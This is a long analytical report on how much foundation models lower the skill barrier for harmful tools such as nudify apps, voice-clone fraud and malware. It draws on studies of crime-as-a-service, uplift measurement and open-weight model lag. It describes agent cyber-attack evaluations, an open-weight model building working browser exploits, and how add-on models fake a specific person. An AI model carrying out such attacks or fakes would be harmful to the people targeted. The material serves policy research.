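# How much foundation models lower the skill needed to build narrow harmful applications

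## What it takes to build a harmful tool, and what a foundation model changes

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt or instruct to do many different jobs. Most people use them for harmless things, but some use them to build narrow harmful applications, which are tools with one harmful purpose. Examples include an app that turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude, a copy of somebody's voice for use in a fraud, and malware (software that breaks into computers or damages them). Malware and photo manipulation are decades old, but foundation models may have changed how much a person has to know, own or spend to cause such harm.

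### Builders and users

Making a harmful tool takes expertise, computing power, data, time and money, and needing less of one doesn't necessarily mean needing less of the others. The skill barrier is only the expertise part, the least a person must know to reach a given harmful result, though people who write about this often use "skill" to mean several of these things at once. Someone who can't program can pay someone who can, but a good programmer with no money can't rent thousands of chips. Faking a particular person requires pictures or recordings of that person, however good the software is.

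The skill required also depends on whether someone builds the tool or only uses it, and users usually need to know far less. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace how builders and users became separate groups in cybercrime. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled enthusiasts wrote their own tools. During the 1990s, newcomers began running other people's tools with little idea of how they worked. Those tools were hard to use, so a trade in customer support grew up around them, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to rent out access and help together than to sell the software. This model, known as crime-as-a-service, provides ready-made criminal tools and assistance to buyers who need little skill of their own. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) describes fraudsters who outsource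 whole activities this way, including cryptocurrency theft.

So using cybercrime tools already took little skill before chatbots. Image abuse is a more recent example of the same split between building a tool and using it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted thousands of publicly shared add-on models for making fake images of specific people. Someone had to train each model, but anyone who downloads one skips that work.

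When AI "lowers the barrier" to building a harmful tool, the effect depends on how many people can use the tool and whether they could already get something as good. If AI helps one competent builder launch an app, thousands of users may do harm without having learned anything. Helping a novice write mediocre malware may have almost no effect, because the novice could already have rented something better.

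### What a foundation model is, and who pays for it

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose it because such a model is unfinished and serves as a common base on which people build many task-specific models. Earlier machine learning took more work for each new task. For hard problems in language or vision, experts had to write rules by hand to turn raw text or pixels into something a learning algorithm could handle.

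A foundation model gets its general ability from a long first stage of training called pre-training. The model is trained on an enormous collection of text, images or sound, using an exercise such as guessing a missing word. The answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label the examples. Each mistake leads to small adjustments in the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The resulting model can often handle tasks that its makers never trained it for. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, which could attempt a new task from a description in ordinary language.

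Pre-training accounts for most of the cost of building a foundation model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with pre-training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. No maker of a fake-nude app could afford that, but none needs to, because once the developer has paid for pre-training, others pay only to run or adjust the model.

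Older figures illustrate how much more it costs to train a foundation model than to run one. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, estimated that the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had just released, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train and between 0.2 and 6 cents to run on a 750-word prompt. Even at the lowest training estimate and the highest running price, training cost as much as about 28 million prompts.

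A foundation model therefore removes the largest requirement for building a harmful tool, but many smaller ones remain. Hughes and colleagues argue that dull logistical work (administration, dealing with customers, getting the money out) keeps many criminal businesses from growing, and a model that writes good code or draws convincing pictures doesn't automatically do any of that work.

### Three ways to use one

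The simplest route is to use a company's own service. The user types a request into an app, or a program sends requests over the internet through an API, and the model runs on the company's machines. The user needs no special hardware or knowledge of machine learning. The company keeps control of the model, so it can train it to refuse, filter what goes in and comes out, watch for patterns of abuse and ban accounts. On this route, these safeguards may be most of the barrier that remains. Hughes and colleagues give the example of Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, whose image generator people used in early 2026 to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. The users didn't have to adapt the model. Hughes and colleagues describe this harm as available "out of the box" and distinguish it from harm that depends on a specialist reworking the model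 first.

That reworking mostly happens through the second route, downloading the model. Anybody can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't undo the release. The developer also can't see what people do with their copies.

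People who download a model can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small dataset so that it does one thing well. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes little computing power. It leaves the large model unchanged and trains only a small add-on that shifts the model's output towards, for example, one style or one face. The add-on is a separate file that other people can use. According to *Deepfakes on Demand*, making one that depicts a particular person takes few images, little time and a consumer-grade laptop.

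In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought that fine-tuning required about as much knowledge as a graduate course in machine learning provides, and that practical experience would help when things went wrong. Two years later *Deepfakes on Demand* found scores of public tutorials. This doesn't clearly show a change over time, because Seger and colleagues had large, highly capable models in mind, while *Deepfakes on Demand* looked at image generators that need far less computing power. Model size still matters a lot. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical skill, and they conclude that the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Because "open-weight" covers both small and large models, a claim about how easy open models are to misuse is of little use unless it specifies the model.

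The third route is to give the job to an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps by itself. In programming, as Hughes and colleagues explain, the model's output includes commands, for example to read or write a file. Software around the model carries out each command and returns the result, and the model then produces the next command. This has made possible what programmers call vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in plain language, pays little attention to the code itself, and asks for repairs when something breaks. People who have never programmed can get small programs this way. But part of the skill moves from writing the code to noticing that it is wrong, and they can end up with increasingly obscure bugs they cannot understand.

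In practice the routes overlap. An agent may run on a company's service or on a downloaded model, and someone who buys a finished app may not know which of the two it uses.

### Better than what?

Uplift usually means how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. People often overlook this comparison. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains over using open documents, search engines and commodity software. It recommends experiments in which one group works with those ordinary resources, a second group also has the AI, and the AI attempts the task alone. The AI-only condition shows whether people in the second group contributed anything or merely passed along the model's answer.

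For crime, the list of ordinary resources has to include tools people can buy or rent. Hughes and colleagues studied discussions on criminal forums and chat channels, and found that people with little skill got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already circulating. The same AI tools would look far more useful if they were compared with writing code from scratch.

Researchers do not use the word "uplift" consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions. The research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Security Institute means help for people with bad intentions, and OpenAI has applied the term to differences between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025)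 calls the concept too poorly defined to measure easily. A claim of uplift should at least name the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison and the period, almost none of which are given in a claim like "AI gives hackers uplift". The *Principles and Guidelines* build these elements into a template for reporting results.

Marginal risk applies the same idea to society as a whole. It is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools allow, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) built a framework around it that also accounts for existing defences. The measure has a weakness when models arrive one after another, because each release can add an acceptably small amount of risk while the total becomes large, as Bengio and colleagues warn. A new model may add almost no risk compared with last year's models but a lot compared with the tools of 2021.

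The way a result is expressed can mislead as well. Take an invented trial in which 200 novices attempt a harmless task that resembles part of a crime. A hundred of them have search engines and ordinary software, and 2 finish. The other hundred also have an AI model, and 10 finish. The difference is 8 percentage points. The ratio, which Vaccaro and colleagues prefer as the main measure, is the second group's success rate divided by the first's:

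10% ÷ 2% = 5

"Five times as many novices succeeded" and "90 per cent of novices still failed" both describe this trial accurately. Vaccaro and colleagues like the ratio because it has no units, so it can be used to compare tasks scored in different ways. But it is unstable when the baseline is small. If one of the two successful novices in the first group had given up, the ratio would have doubled to 10, while the difference would have risen only from 8 points to 9. If both had given up, the ratio would have been infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the AI has given people a new ability, which is reasonable if the true baseline is zero. But a group of 100 people who each have a 2 per cent chance of success will produce no successes about 13 per cent of the time. The difference in points is more stable and converts directly into people. If 10,000 similar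 novices tried, 800 more would finish. Neither number is very useful without the baseline.

### What the usual measures miss

Evidence about the skill barrier comes in several forms, and none of them measures harm completely.

- The share of people who finish a task is the standard result of a trial. Researchers can't ethically have volunteers commit the real crime, so they use a safe substitute, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that performance on substitutes doesn't always predict performance on the real thing. A trial also recruits people who have agreed to try, so it can't show how many would bother.
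- Time is easy to record. The *Principles and Guidelines* warn that speed can improve while human ability doesn't. An hour saved matters enormously to someone producing fakes by the thousand and hardly at all to someone with one target and a free month.
- Cost usually means the price of an image, a prompt or a subscription. That leaves out failed attempts, the builder's labour and the expense of finding customers or victims.
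- Prevalence is the share of people a harm has reached. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2 per cent said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Victims who never found out are missing from such a figure, and it does not show how much skill the perpetrators had.
- Reported losses put fraud into money. Bengio and colleagues note that embarrassment and fear of further harm keep people and institutions from reporting. Even a complete total would not reveal how many victims would have paid anyway, without a cloned voice.

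### Where people disagree

Sources disagree about who gains from AI tools. Europol holds that accessible AI tools let cybercriminals lower the barrier to entry, while Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding help largely benefited people who were already skilled. Some of this disagreement arises because they cover different subjects. Europol's statement includes fraud and sexual exploitation as well as hacking, whereas Hughes and colleagues studied forum discussions of hacking, where someone who has just installed a fake-nude app is unlikely to appear. They still disagree about malware.

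The effect of easier tools depends partly on whether lack of skill was the main obstacle, which could easily differ between fake sexual images and fraud. If few people made fake sexual images because few knew how, easy tools should lead to many more such images. If fraud depends mainly on reaching victims and moving their money, even a perfect voice clone would not remove the main difficulty.

The remaining dispute is about where safeguards work. Refusals and account bans apply on a company's own service, where Hughes and colleagues see encouraging signs that they prevent some criminal use. They do much less once the weights are public, because people can remove them. Bengio and colleagues observe that websites that host models can take down a dangerous one, which stops many casual users but not a determined person who can find another copy. How much this helps depends on how many of the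 people doing harm are casual users. Measures outside the model, such as removing an app from a store or cutting off its payments, can work whichever model the builder used, but only against a visible business.

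## The view that the skill barrier has largely fallen

Before there was much misuse of language models to study, researchers predicted that the models would make harmful activities easier. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, pointed out that spam, misinformation and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) all depend on someone who can write convincingly. It said a model that wrote well "could lower existing barriers to carrying out these activities and increase their efficacy".

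A year later Bommasani and colleagues forecast in more detail that harmful content would become more convincing, cheaper and easier to tailor to its target. One Russian operation aimed at Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and people in Russia later paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article. With a foundation model, a few editors correcting its mistakes could replace the hired writers. Bommasani and colleagues also expected harassers and extortionists to produce material about a single victim. They noted that a skilled user needed several hours to make a credible deepfake with editing software. "Foundation models lower this barrier to use", they wrote, because people can try something, see the result and quickly try again.

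In 2023 Seger and colleagues applied similar reasoning to models that anyone can download. They conceded that few people had the talent and computing power to run and modify the most capable ones, but they didn't expect this to prevent misuse for long. More people were learning the skills, and better algorithms were reducing the computing power required. An attacker might not need much computing power anyway, since one serious flaw in a power grid's software could be enough.

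The forecasts were most accurate about images, where thousands of shared add-on models and Grok's image generator have replaced much of the skilled editing. For text, *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. The effect on influence campaigns is less clear, because the $12.2 million paid for a whole operation and cheaper text reduces only the part spent on writing.

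### From a finished model to a harmful tool

The present-day argument starts from the fact that the developer has already paid for pre-training, so later users don't have to. Adapting the finished model is much cheaper than building one from scratch, and Seger and colleagues expected this to remain true even as the largest training runs became more expensive.

The builder can then offer the adapted model through an app. To use invented numbers, if someone spends 200 hours learning to build an app and then building it, and 10,000 people use it, that is 72 seconds of skilled work per user.

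Until recently, someone in this chain still had to understand the task. The boldest part of the argument is that agents may remove that requirement too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier, before it stalled. A long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

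*Open-weight models*, a running list from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Both tests show that a downloadable model can do work that used to require an expert, which is a big part of the claim. But researchers designed the tests and could tell when the model had succeeded, so the results don't show that a novice could get the same work out of the model. Controlled trials, including RAND's test of agents, address that question more directly.

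### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what happens as training gets cheaper. They write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that someone spends on training:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The inner function, f_h, converts money into a number of calculations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function, f_a, converts calculations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Together they produce two effects:

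- **Access effect:** a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford to train a model that reaches it.
- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders also move ahead.

Training a model to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. By then, large companies could train much better models.

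Small actors remain behind, but whether that matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, and latecomers could then catch up because the leaders had little room left to improve. Fake nudes and cloned voices plausibly have a similar ceiling, because a better model adds little once a fake convinces the people who see or hear it. Malware is different because it has to get past defences that also improve, so an ability that was impressive two years ago may no longer work.

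In the basic version of this model, people can use only AI systems they train themselves. As Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, published weights remove that restriction. Someone who downloads an AI system doesn't have to wait for training to become affordable.

### What a million-dollar capability costs later

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the cost of training. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single capability score, *C*, and related it to the number of calculations used in training, *F*:

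C = k log F + b

Here *k* is how much capability extra computing buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Llama models they put *k* at 0.168, and they found that *b* rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. To reach the same capability a year later, a developer therefore needs fewer calculations by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If a capability costs $1,000,000 to train today and nothing else changes, it will cost 1,000,000 ÷ 6², or about $28,000, after two years. After three it will cost 1,000,000 ÷ 6³, or about $4,600. Falling chip prices would reduce these figures further.

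The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on which Llama family they used to set *k*. Bengio and colleagues cite an earlier range of twofold to sixfold. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023–2025. It tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least computing power so far, which is close to what a latecomer cares about. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers had used unusually large amounts of computing power. Other models easily look efficient by comparison.

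| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after two years | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| 6× | $28,000 | $4,600 |
| 16× | $3,900 | $240 |
| 50× | $400 | $8 |

The bottom row is hard to take seriously as a forecast, but it does show how much depends on the rate.

Using one rate for everybody is also a problem. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small language models to see how much each had contributed. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but for small training runs Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as the training run grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

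A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, while a hundredfold gain is only about 1.5-fold. At 1.5-fold, the million-dollar capability would still cost more than $400,000 after two years. That is probably too pessimistic for this example, because a million-dollar training run would produce a much larger model than the tiny ones in the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that algorithms may have favoured large runs because companies were building ever larger ones, and that researchers with limited computing power might find improvements for small runs. Still, Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test it, so it is uncertain whether their sixfold figure applies to a hobbyist's budget.

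Most people who misuse AI never train a foundation model, so the price of running one matters more to them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites annual price drops of 9-fold to 900-fold for a fixed level of capability, depending on the benchmark and the level. Better algorithms explain only part of this, accounting for a drop of about 3.2-fold a year for open-weight models at a fixed score on a test of advanced science questions. Cheaper chips, changes in pricing, and training small models on the output of large ones also contribute.

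### How far behind the open models are

Someone who relies on downloaded models has to wait for an open-weight model to match an ability that a closed model already has. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this delay averaged three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For the period since January 2026, it found an average delay of four months, with a capability gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

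Newer measurements cover particular skills and give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September. AISI had measured a cyber gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean the gap has widened again.

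The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that run on a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. One of them, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, scored 74 per cent on advanced science questions on which OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent seven months before. Epoch cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

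*How far behind are open models* gives that caution some support. It compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't tune for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's figures had the same bias, the four-month lag would be closer to eight months, and models that run on a gaming card would be one to two years behind. The longer lag would matter to a hacker who needs the latest abilities, but much less to someone making fake nudes if the models of two years ago were already good enough.

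### Who benefits first

A sceptic can accept all of these figures and still argue that the same progress helps defenders, and helps them sooner. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the leading companies aren't waiting for costs to fall. Pilz and colleagues add that these companies keep their best algorithms secret and that some design their own chips. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithmic progress has also favoured developers with more computing power. The leading companies could use their lead to find weaknesses in software before anyone with a less capable model can exploit them, which is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time.

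Defenders can also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its CEO, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

But a lead helps defenders only if they can act on it in time. In the same article Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls Delangue's claim overstated and points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't. The Firefox test supports this, because the defenders had already found and fixed the flaws and the remaining weakness was the delay before users got the update. Pilz and colleagues also warn that some technologies favour attackers even when the defender has the better model, and that near a performance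 ceiling there may be little or no lead.

Bommasani and colleagues hoped that foundation models would be good at detecting harmful content, and that large platforms could afford detectors that most abusers couldn't evade. Even so, they expected much misuse to succeed without the largest models, partly because attackers can quickly generate new versions until one evades detection. Detection is also a limited remedy for fake sexual images, because even a platform with an excellent detector may take down a fake nude of a schoolgirl only after her classmates have seen it.

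## The view that skill was rarely the main obstacle

Sceptics can accept that models are getting cheaper and better. They argue that most people who wanted to commit cybercrime could already rent the tools they couldn't build, and that those who failed usually did so for reasons other than a lack of skill, such as having no safe way to collect the money. If so, better models remove an obstacle that few criminals still faced.

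### Six steps for judging added risk

In early 2024 *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* set out six steps for testing any claim that open-weight models make a particular danger worse. One of its worked examples is the use of AI to search software for security flaws:

1. **Identify the threat.** The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks.
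3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** There was no known case of criminals using an open model successfully for this purpose. Closed models weren't clearly safer, because an attacker and a defender may make the same request.
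5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Language models had already improved a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep their access to the best tools and will spend money on using them.

The result was a low marginal risk. But the framework isn't built to favour the sceptics. The same steps gave a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images, because a finished add-on model is much easier for a non-expert to use than Photoshop.

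The Firefox test of GLM-5.3 has since made the answer to step four outdated. Anyone who still calls the risk low now has to rely much more on steps five and six, although the test isn't evidence of criminal use.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* also applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found every analysis incomplete except the one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A study of phishing hardly considered how well email filters already work. A study of disinformation showed that AI makes the writing cheaper, but left out the cost of running accounts and avoiding moderators, which is probably larger. Seger and colleagues discussed malware without comparing open models with what a person could find online or get from a closed model.

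The studies could still be right, but because of these gaps they hadn't shown, on their own, that open models add to the risk. A study that never measured the added risk can't show that it is small either, so the result gives sceptics a reason to ask for better evidence, but little more.

### What criminals could already rent

For cybercrime, much of the sceptical case depends on step two, because crime-as-a-service was well established before chatbots. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes a very small core of people who develop new attacks, a slightly larger group who package and sell them, and far more who only run or rent the results.

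Lusthaus (2025) describes a similar division of labour among coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and the people who protect them, and finds that some groups are organised much like firms. Someone who can't program can still work in such a group.

There is a rough precedent for free malware code. According to Collier and colleagues, selling copies of the well-known malware Zeus stopped being profitable after its source code leaked, and "Zeus-as-a-service" appeared as another way to make money from it. Apparently some customers would still pay for a working service when the code itself was free. If AI makes malware code nearly free, the same could happen again.

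However, this history is also a problem for the sceptics. Collier and colleagues treat it as generally accepted that rented services helped cybercrime grow over the previous fifteen to twenty years. *Plug and Prey*, a study of anonymous online markets, likewise describes outsourcing as lowering the barriers for aspiring criminals. So lack of skill probably did keep people out once, and removing that barrier probably led to more crime. The sceptics' argument therefore also depends on rented services having already let in most of the would-be criminals who lacked the skill. That is plausible for booters, which are easily rented services that knock websites offline, but much less plausible for anything that criminals can't easily buy.

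Hughes and colleagues add a social reason why a chatbot may not turn many beginners into hackers. People join hacking communities partly for company, status and a shared identity, and forum members don't want these from an AI. Hughes and colleagues think that much of the excitement about chatbots sold as criminal tutors is itself a group pastime, like installing a hacker's operating system and never doing much with it. Beginners who only want a result can use a ready-made script instead.

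The social argument is fairly convincing for people who want to become hackers, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants a single fake nude of an ex-girlfriend and has no interest in joining anything.

### Where AI fits into a criminal business

A criminal with the right tools still has a business to run. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) analyses cybercrime as a kind of entrepreneurship and divides its growth into six stages. The last column of this table applies that model to AI, partly using the possibilities that Hughes and colleagues discuss.

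| Stage | What it covers | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Whatever makes the crime possible at all | Creates new targets, such as company chatbots and insecure AI-written code |
| Barriers to entry | The skill and resources needed to start | Makes coding, writing and faking images easier |
| Paths to scale | Ways to grow beyond the first attempts | Makes it cheaper to approach more victims, in more languages |
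| Bottlenecks | Whatever slows growth, such as administration and cashing out | Coding help changes little; agents might change more |
| Defenders | How far defenders are absent or ineffective | Makes criminal material more varied and harder to recognise, but also helps defenders |
| Saturation | Limits set by competition and the supply of victims | Brings in more competitors for the same victims |

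A coding assistant mostly affects the second stage. Suppose a scheme takes 100 hours of work a month, of which 10 are programming (these numbers are invented). If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the total becomes:

10 ÷ 10 + 90 = 91 hours

Even instant programming would save only 10 of the 100 hours. The other 90 are spent maintaining servers, fixing bugs, keeping accounts and answering customers, which Collier and colleagues compare to an office job. They found that the boredom leads to burnout, which has caused some suppliers to shut down their services.

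Money is another constraint. A criminal start-up can't raise outside investment, so its profits have to pay the people running it and fund anything new. A post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, by the team behind the six-stage model, compared this to running a technology company "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

Hughes and colleagues saw signs of these later limits on criminal forums. Since January 2026, members have often announced that they finished software with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Saturation also affects people who fill websites with cheap articles to earn advertising revenue. When their income fell, which they blamed partly on Google's AI summaries, they used AI to produce even more articles. This keeps some of them in business but adds to the saturation.

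The six-stage model works less well for harm that doesn't involve running a business. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate has no customers to answer and no money to launder, so several of the obstacles in the table don't apply. Hughes and colleagues consider AI-enabled harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

### Little change, or gains for the skilled

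Sceptics often merge two claims, both of which appear in the work of Hughes and colleagues. The first is that AI has so far changed cybercrime very little. The second is that AI mainly helps people who already have skill, because they know what to ask for and can tell when the answer is wrong. Both claims imply that a novice with a chatbot won't get very far, but the second also implies that AI could make skilled people more capable.

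If ten skilled builders each run one criminal service and AI changes little, there will still be about ten services next year, of similar quality and at similar prices. If AI lets each builder run three, there could be thirty, although nobody new has learned to program. Customers would get more choice and probably lower prices without becoming more skilled.

The claim that only skilled people benefit isn't very reassuring, because their unskilled customers gain as well. If the number of services grew from ten to thirty, harm could rise substantially, though it wouldn't necessarily triple, because the services might compete for the same victims.

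Hughes and colleagues allow for something like this even in "vibercrime", the milder of their two future scenarios. In that scenario, the basic business models stay the same, but one coder can look after far more projects and work for several groups. Newcomers also flood the market with fragile products they can't maintain.

### The case against the sceptics

The most obvious objection is that the sceptical evidence is getting old. *Silicon den* and *Cybercrime is (often) boring* both came out before ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues extended their data to July 2026, and they date the mass adoption of AI coding in the cybercrime underground to January 2026. They still found that AI coding worked well only for skilled people. This supports the sceptics, since the pattern had held through several generations of better models. But it can't show how much supervision the next generation of models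 will need, and the gap between novices and experts could shrink quickly if agents learn to find and fix their own mistakes.

Another problem with using bought tools as the baseline is that criminal sellers can use AI too, so their tools may already include its benefits. Suppose AI has doubled the quality of both what a novice can make and what the same novice can rent. Comparing the two would show no change, even though the novice can now do more harm either way. The comparison is still right for deciding whether a chatbot adds anything for that novice today, but it can't measure AI's overall effect on crime.

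Ready-made tools also have weaknesses that custom-made ones might avoid. Criminals reuse the same scripts, phishing messages and website templates, and defenders learn to recognise them. Hughes and colleagues report that sellers often give a script away only after it has become less effective. AI can make recognition harder by producing many variations, but the same researchers found that hiding automated activity this way still takes a lot of human work.

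Collier and colleagues list trust and funding alongside skill as barriers, because buyers of ready-made tools have to find a seller in communities full of scammers and often pay a high price for something they then have to get working. A person who can make the tool alone avoids these problems.

AI doesn't always remove the need for a seller, though. Hughes and colleagues observed a notable increase in scams in 2026, many involving fake offers of access to Anthropic's Claude models. People who use a model directly through the company that runs it depend on that company, which can close their accounts and may be able to help the police. Downloaded models avoid both problems, but Hughes and colleagues found that forum users considered the models they could run themselves to be slow, demanding and generally much worse.

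The most damaging objection to the sceptical view may be that agents could take over the dull work that sceptics rely on heavily as a limit, without quitting out of boredom as a person might. In the invented scheme above, if agents also halved the other 90 hours, the total would fall to 1 + 45 = 46 hours. One person could then run two schemes in less time than one used to take.

Hughes and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Their more extreme scenario, the "Stand-Alone Complex", is a criminal gang in a box, in which agents do most of the work of running a service. They found almost no discussion of using agents this way before 2026, and then some use for administration, maintenance and running bots. Even in the extreme scenario, they expect people to remain necessary because improvised tools break and police and technology companies respond. Criminals would also compete harder for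 infected computers, hosting and ways to receive payments, because cheap labour alone would not make these plentiful.

### What evidence would settle it

Prices could help distinguish between these views if researchers can also estimate sales. If novices can build their own tools, they should stop renting them, and the price and sales of criminal services should fall. If skilled builders gain most, prices should fall while sales rise. If AI changes little, it should have little effect on either. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for fake nudes as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. Police raids and changes in demand also affect prices, so researchers would need to follow several markets for a few years.

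To test the claims about skill more directly, trials would need to include experts as well as novices, give one group good ready-made tools instead of just a search engine, and be repeated as models improve. Testing only novices can't show whether models make little difference overall or help skilled people most.

Neither method would show much about the dull work. Investigators could study that by recording how many people ran each criminal service they shut down, and how many of them had any previous connection to the underground. Smaller crews running services of the same size would suggest that agents are easing the bottleneck. A rise in offenders who had never dealt with a forum or a seller would suggest that newcomers no longer need the existing market.

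## Nonconsensual sexual images: from specialist software to apps and chatbots

Most of the sceptics' arguments concern criminal businesses, so the dispute over fake sexual images is narrower. It is about whether the user needs any skill once a builder has packaged the tool. Since late 2017, the tools have gone from face-swapping software to dedicated nudify apps (apps, websites and bots sold for making fake nudes), and then to general chatbots that can edit pictures.

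### Face-swapping software

The first stage became widely known when Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here*, reported on a pornographic video with a film star's face pasted over the performer's. Its maker, whose Reddit username "deepfakes" became the name for the genre, had used a machine learning algorithm, open-source code and other easily accessible materials.

The code was free, but using it was close to building a tool. Anyone who wanted a fake had to collect photos of the victim's face and train a model on them, then start again for the next victim. The algorithm had to process hundreds of photos of each face, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in California.

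People who couldn't do this could pay someone who could. Makers on MrDeepFakes, a site that closed in 2025, charged an average of $87.50 per video (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, 2025). But the site accepted only celebrities as targets (Cui, Wu and Zhang, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026), so a customer who wanted a fake of a classmate had to look elsewhere.

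Private individuals were targets even then. VICE's *The Toxic Online Culture of AI-Assisted Porn* describes Reddit users sharing fakes of their high school girlfriends before Reddit shut down the original forum. By January 2019, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* reported that makers targeted everyday women as well as celebrities.

### One photograph and one click

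DeepNude, a $50 app, removed almost all of this work. As Cole reported in *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* (2019), it turned one photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude with a single click, though it didn't work on photographs of men.

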